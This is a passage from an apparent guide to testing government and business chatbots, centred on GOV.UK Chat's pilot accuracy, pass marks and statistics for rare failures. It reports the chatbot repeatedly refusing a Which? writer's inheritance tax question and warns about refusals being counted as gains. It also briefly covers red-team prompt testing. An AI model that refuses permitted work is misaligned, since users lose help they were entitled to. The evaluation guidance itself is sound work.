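Each new version was supposed to improve at least one criterion without making any other worse. This is a good rule because it stops developers from presenting less complete answers or more refusals as a gain in accuracy. The developers used judge models to test changes quickly, and had content designers and subject experts read the conversation logs. Automatic monitoring of the live chatbot flags possible problems for people to review.

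Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the two pilots. The model for the web pilot comes from ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*, and the model for the app pilot from the government's official record, DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025):

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 |
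| Language model | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Reviewed for quality | 1,084 question-answer pairs | Answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |
| Survey responses analysed | 576 | 45 |

The researchers also watched people use the chatbot. For the web pilot, they ran 99 remote sessions with five timed tasks per participant, and asked 15 people to keep a diary for a week. For the app pilot, they showed 144 people answers at different speeds. Users found the average response time of 10.7 seconds acceptable but were more satisfied with simulated faster answers. One way to reduce the wait would be to show the start of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, but this would require redesigning some of the safety checks.

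In the web pilot, people phrased some questions so vaguely that the chatbot couldn't answer with confidence, and they sometimes got no answer at all. Carefully worded test questions would probably have missed this problem. The developers responded by having the chatbot ask clarifying questions. It now answers 88 percent of in-scope questions.

Accuracy rose from 76 percent in the earliest test to 90 percent in the latest. The standard was strict, because assessors rated an answer accurate only if it met all the requirements for published GOV.UK content. Many of the "inaccurate" answers dealt correctly with part of a question and left out the rest. If the 90 percent refers to the answers that the chatbot gave, the results for 100 in-scope questions would be roughly:

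accurate answers: 88 × 90% = 79
inaccurate or incomplete answers: 88 × 10% = 9
no answer: 12

In a survey of app users, 73 percent found the chatbot useful and 64 percent were satisfied. These percentages match 33 and 29 of the 45 responses from the app pilot. With so few responses, the true share who found it useful could plausibly be between 59 and 84 percent, even if the people who replied were typical of all 641 users.

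### Why accuracy rose from 76 to 90 percent

The Government Digital Service credits both its data scientists and advances in the underlying models. The published scores can't show how much each contributed, because so much changed at once. During development, the team changed how it split pages into passages, prioritised current and relevant types of document, added a router, rewrote the system prompt and built new safety checks. It also replaced GPT-4o with Claude.

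The users changed as well. The web pilot was for people looking for business support, who reached the chatbot through 30 pages on subjects such as setting up a company, while the app pilot covered a wider range of topics. Clarifying questions may also have raised the score by turning vague questions into easier ones. This helps users, but it doesn't mean the chatbot became better at answering a given question.

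Testing the old and new designs with both models would separate the effect of the design from the effect of the model. The team may have done this, since the developers describe measuring every change. But an organisation that copies GOV.UK Chat's router or prompt can't infer from the published figures that it will get a 14-point gain.

A pilot can test a mitigation if the organisation assigns users at random. The shop could give half of its pilot customers a chatbot instructed to state exceptions and the other half the same chatbot without that instruction. It should randomise by customer rather than by message, so that nobody switches versions during a conversation. Graders would then mark a random sample of answers from each version.

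A pilot that splits customers between the two versions requires more grading than a test in which both versions answer the same questions. To detect a drop in the error rate from 20 to 13 percent, the shop would need to grade about 440 answers from each version, ideally each to a different customer. In the earlier example, about 240 shared questions were enough. But the pilot questions come from real customers, and the shop can also count how many people in each group phone for help afterwards.

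### The launch and the first outside checks

GDS made the chatbot available in the GOV.UK app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and officially launched it on 14 May. Between those dates, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, and performance matched the recent pilot, according to *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026). *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users in the week of the launch. Releasing a chatbot quietly at first limits the harm from any fault that the pilots missed.

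Outside testers soon found faults. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which explains tax to people who can't afford an adviser, asked the chatbot common tax questions in May. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) gives three examples:

| Question | Answer | LITRG's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Does someone with £5,000 of bank interest need to file a tax return? | Gave the £10,000 threshold and mentioned that other factors could matter | Comprehensive and useful |
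| Is capital gains tax due on a house given to a sister? | No tax would arise | Wrong, because the law generally treats a gift as a disposal at market value |
| Does someone with a £33,000 pension have to repay the winter fuel payment? | No, followed by advice to check total income | Partly correct but potentially misleading, because other income could take the total over £35,000 |

A grader who reads the third answer to the end will find the condition about total income, but a pensioner who stops at "No" may miss it. Testers can find out how often this happens by asking users afterwards what they would do.

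Tax expert Dan Neidle also criticised the chatbot's answers on childcare and capital gains tax in The Times, according to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026). Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service* describes the childcare example. The chatbot was asked whether someone earning £99,000 would lose tax-free childcare after a £1,000 rise. It replied that they would remain eligible and that no upper limit affected them at that level. People lose the benefit when their adjusted income exceeds £100,000. The rise would take this person exactly to the limit, so the conclusion could be right, but a parent who relied on the answer might accept a small bonus and lose the benefit.

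GOV.UK Chat repeatedly declined to explain to a writer for Which?, the consumer organisation, how to reduce inheritance tax, even after the writer reworded the question. The chatbot doesn't give advice, so the refusal may follow its rules, but the writer still got no help. It answered a question about tax on rent fairly well.

These checks don't disprove the 90 percent figure. LITRG found lower accuracy but acknowledges that it asked far fewer questions, all about tax. Accuracy could be 90 percent across all topics and well below that for tax. One possible reason for lower accuracy on tax is that the chatbot doesn't use the tax authority's technical manuals, as Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) points out. Tax was among the most popular topics after the soft launch, so a separate accuracy figure for tax would be more useful to many users than the overall one.

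### Setting the pass marks

An organisation should decide what counts as a pass before it sees the results. Otherwise, a team that has spent months on a chatbot can persuade itself that 88 percent is close enough to a target of 90. IMDA recommends strict limits for failures that could cause severe harm, and comparisons where no obvious absolute standard exists. The team can compare the chatbot with human performance, similar products, the underlying model or the previous version.

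Here is an example for the shop:

| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Promises of a refund the shop won't pay, in 100 questions about exceptions | None |
| Error rate per question | Whole confidence interval below 5% |
| Error rate compared with the previous version | Confidence interval rules out an increase of more than 2 points |
| Error rate compared with staff | Confidence interval rules out an error rate more than 2 points above theirs |
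| Needless refusals | No more than 5% of questions the documents answer |

The last mark stops the chatbot from passing the others by declining difficult questions.

The marks refer to confidence intervals because a good score on a small test may be luck. If the chatbot gets six of 200 questions wrong, its measured error rate is 3 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 1.4 to 6.4 percent, so the true rate could still be above 5 percent. With 15 errors in 500 questions, the measured rate would also be 3 percent, but the upper end of the interval would be 4.9 percent and the chatbot would pass.

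Finding no significant difference between two versions doesn't prove that they are equally good. Suppose the new version corrects six of the old version's errors on 200 questions and makes six new ones. The difference is zero, but the interval extends 3.4 points in each direction, so the new version could still be 3 points worse. If a larger test had the same proportions of corrected and new errors, the shop would need about 580 questions to rule out an increase of more than 2 points in the error rate.

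According to Public Sector Network, the minister then responsible for digital government told The Times that GOV.UK Chat was "much more accurate than the human context". A fair test of such a claim would let staff ask callers about their circumstances and pass hard cases to colleagues, as they normally can. Otherwise, it would underestimate how accurate staff are.

IMDA describes how Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, decides whether a chatbot passes its safety test. Litmus sends the chatbot 1,600 prompts that try to provoke unsafe, embarrassing or inappropriate responses. By default, the chatbot passes if at least 95 percent of its responses are safe, so it can fail up to 80 prompts. Some failures are allowed because few users will attack a government chatbot persistently, and no chatbot can resist every attack. Agencies can change the threshold, but any response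 that could seriously mislead citizens requires investigation, whatever the overall score.

The 95 percent standard is for safety under provocation, and the shop shouldn't apply it to accuracy without further thought. Only a few customers will try to trick the chatbot, but everyone who asks it an ordinary question is exposed to its usual error rate.

A pass mark can turn out to be too lenient or too strict. IMDA points out that a chatbot with 99 percent accuracy may still be dangerous if the remaining 1 percent of answers can cause serious harm. In that case, the organisation testing the chatbot should tighten the mark. It may relax the mark if the failures are minor or another safeguard catches them, but it should record the evidence and the reason for the change.

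### What zero failures can prove

A strict limit of no failures seems reassuring, but its value depends on the number of attempts. If a chatbot fails with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* attempts is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, testers set this chance to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

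(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. It gives these 95 percent upper bounds when testers see no failures:

| Attempts without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 508 | 0.6% |
| 1,600 | 0.19% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The second row comes from GOV.UK Chat. During the two pilots, users made 508 attempts to trick it into giving an inappropriate or harmful response, and its safeguards blocked them all. Even so, the true success rate of such attempts could be as high as about one in 170.

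Even this bound assumes that the team detected every attempt, and that the attempts were independent and resembled future ones. A trick that got past both the chatbot and the monitoring would not be counted among the 508. If a few people made most of the attempts, they provide less information than 508 independent ones would. More skilled attackers may also arrive after the launch. DSIT acknowledges in its official record that nobody can guarantee that every attempt will fail.

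IMDA's guide contains a mistake on this subject. A footnote gives roughly 10,000 prompts as the number needed to detect a failure rate of 0.01 percent with 99.99 percent confidence. The correct calculation is:

n = ln(1 − 0.9999) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 92,000

If a chatbot fails on one prompt in 10,000, testing it with 10,000 prompts gives only about a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 30,000 prompts. Sending enormous numbers of prompts is therefore an impractical way to find rare failures. It is usually better to have people look for them deliberately, for example by asking about every exception in the refund policy.

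Even in a large pilot, a rare failure can go unnoticed. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a dangerous error. The 23,838 questions in GOV.UK Chat's web pilot would have had a 91 percent chance of producing at least one such answer, but the 1,084 question-answer pairs that people reviewed would have had only about a 10 percent chance of including one. Automatic monitoring helps only if it can detect that kind of error.

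### Checking the records

Organisations often judge a chatbot after release by its logs, for instance by how many conversations end with the customer's problem solved, but those records need testing too. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), by the US Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), covers two chat services that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs for people with unpaid taxes or missing returns. One is an automated chatbot with preprogrammed answers, and the other is a live chat with staff. The chatbot doesn't use generative AI, and most of the faulty data concerned the live chat, but a company with a language model could easily make the same mistakes.

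According to the records, one employee had handled as many as 603 chats at once, although the system allowed only three. Employees may have left finished chats open, which would have inflated the recorded time. The records for 2023 and 2024 contained 635,684 codes for how chats had ended but only 613,056 chats. Some employees had chosen several codes for one chat, and others had chosen none. Managers knew that the totals didn't match but hadn't investigated.

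The categories were also a poor measure of success. A chat counted as resolved if the employee either dealt with the question or referred the person to another part of the IRS, so someone who still had no answer could count as a success. The chatbot asked users whether its information had helped and told them the IRS was collecting their feedback to improve the service, but IRS officials told the auditors that they neither collected nor reviewed the responses.

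The IRS didn't have reliable data to support its statement that automated chatbots had reduced demand for phone calls. It had nevertheless made the live chat permanent in June 2025. It agreed with all nine of the auditors' recommendations, including checking the data and setting performance measures.

The auditors also tried the chatbot themselves. They followed 206 paths through its menus, and 29 led to responses that needed improvement, such as broken links or a form without instructions. They typed in 53 terms, including "Debit Card", and for 44 of them the chatbot either didn't recognise the term or gave an insufficient response. The Spanish version had no search box. The IRS says it has since corrected the broken links and insufficient responses, and it has asked its supplier to add a Spanish search function.

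The shop can check its own log in a similar way, by running 50 test conversations with known outcomes and seeing whether the log records them correctly. People should also read a random sample of conversations marked "resolved", because a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to continue the chat or complain.

### When to test again

Test results apply to the version the organisation tested, with the documents and users it had at the time. IMDA recommends retesting on a regular schedule, after user feedback reveals something the tests didn't cover, and after significant changes to the application. A scheduled check can use a small selection of the original questions, but after a significant change the organisation should repeat the full tests.

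For the shop, this could mean:

| What has changed | What to test |
|---|---|
| The model or its settings | All held-out questions on the old and new versions, including refusals and strict limits |
| The system prompt, search or filters | The same, plus the component that changed |
| A policy page | Questions that depend on the page, after updating their reference answers |
| The users, such as a new country or language | New questions from those users, followed by a small pilot |
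| Nothing that the shop knows of | A small fixed set of questions every week |

A new model needs the full test even if it is better on average, because it may handle the old instructions differently. The judge model also needs to be checked again. GDS designed GOV.UK Chat to move to new models as they become available. The chatbot's official record gives the exact version of Claude Sonnet 4 used in the app pilot, so the team can tell whether a later score came from the same model.

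Documents change more often. GOV.UK Chat searches about 100,000 pages, and the collection changes daily, so nobody could repeat every test after every edit. The shop can find the questions an edit affects by checking which reference answers list the edited page as a source. When it changes the return period from 14 to 21 days, it can immediately run all the questions about that period, and a few about other rules in case the new page has displaced another in the search results.

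A change of users is easier to overlook because the software stays the same. If the shop starts selling to schools, customers will ask questions about bulk orders and invoices, and the old accuracy figure won't cover them. GDS plans to test ways of offering GOV.UK Chat on the GOV.UK website as well as in the app, where people currently have to sign in. Website visitors may ask different questions from app users, so the team will need a new sample of questions even if the model and guidance don't change.

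The shop should also decide in advance when to withdraw a version. It could release each update to 5 percent of customers first, keep the previous version ready, and switch back if the chatbot promises a refund that the policy rules out. The corrected version then has to pass the full test, with new held-out questions, before more customers use it.
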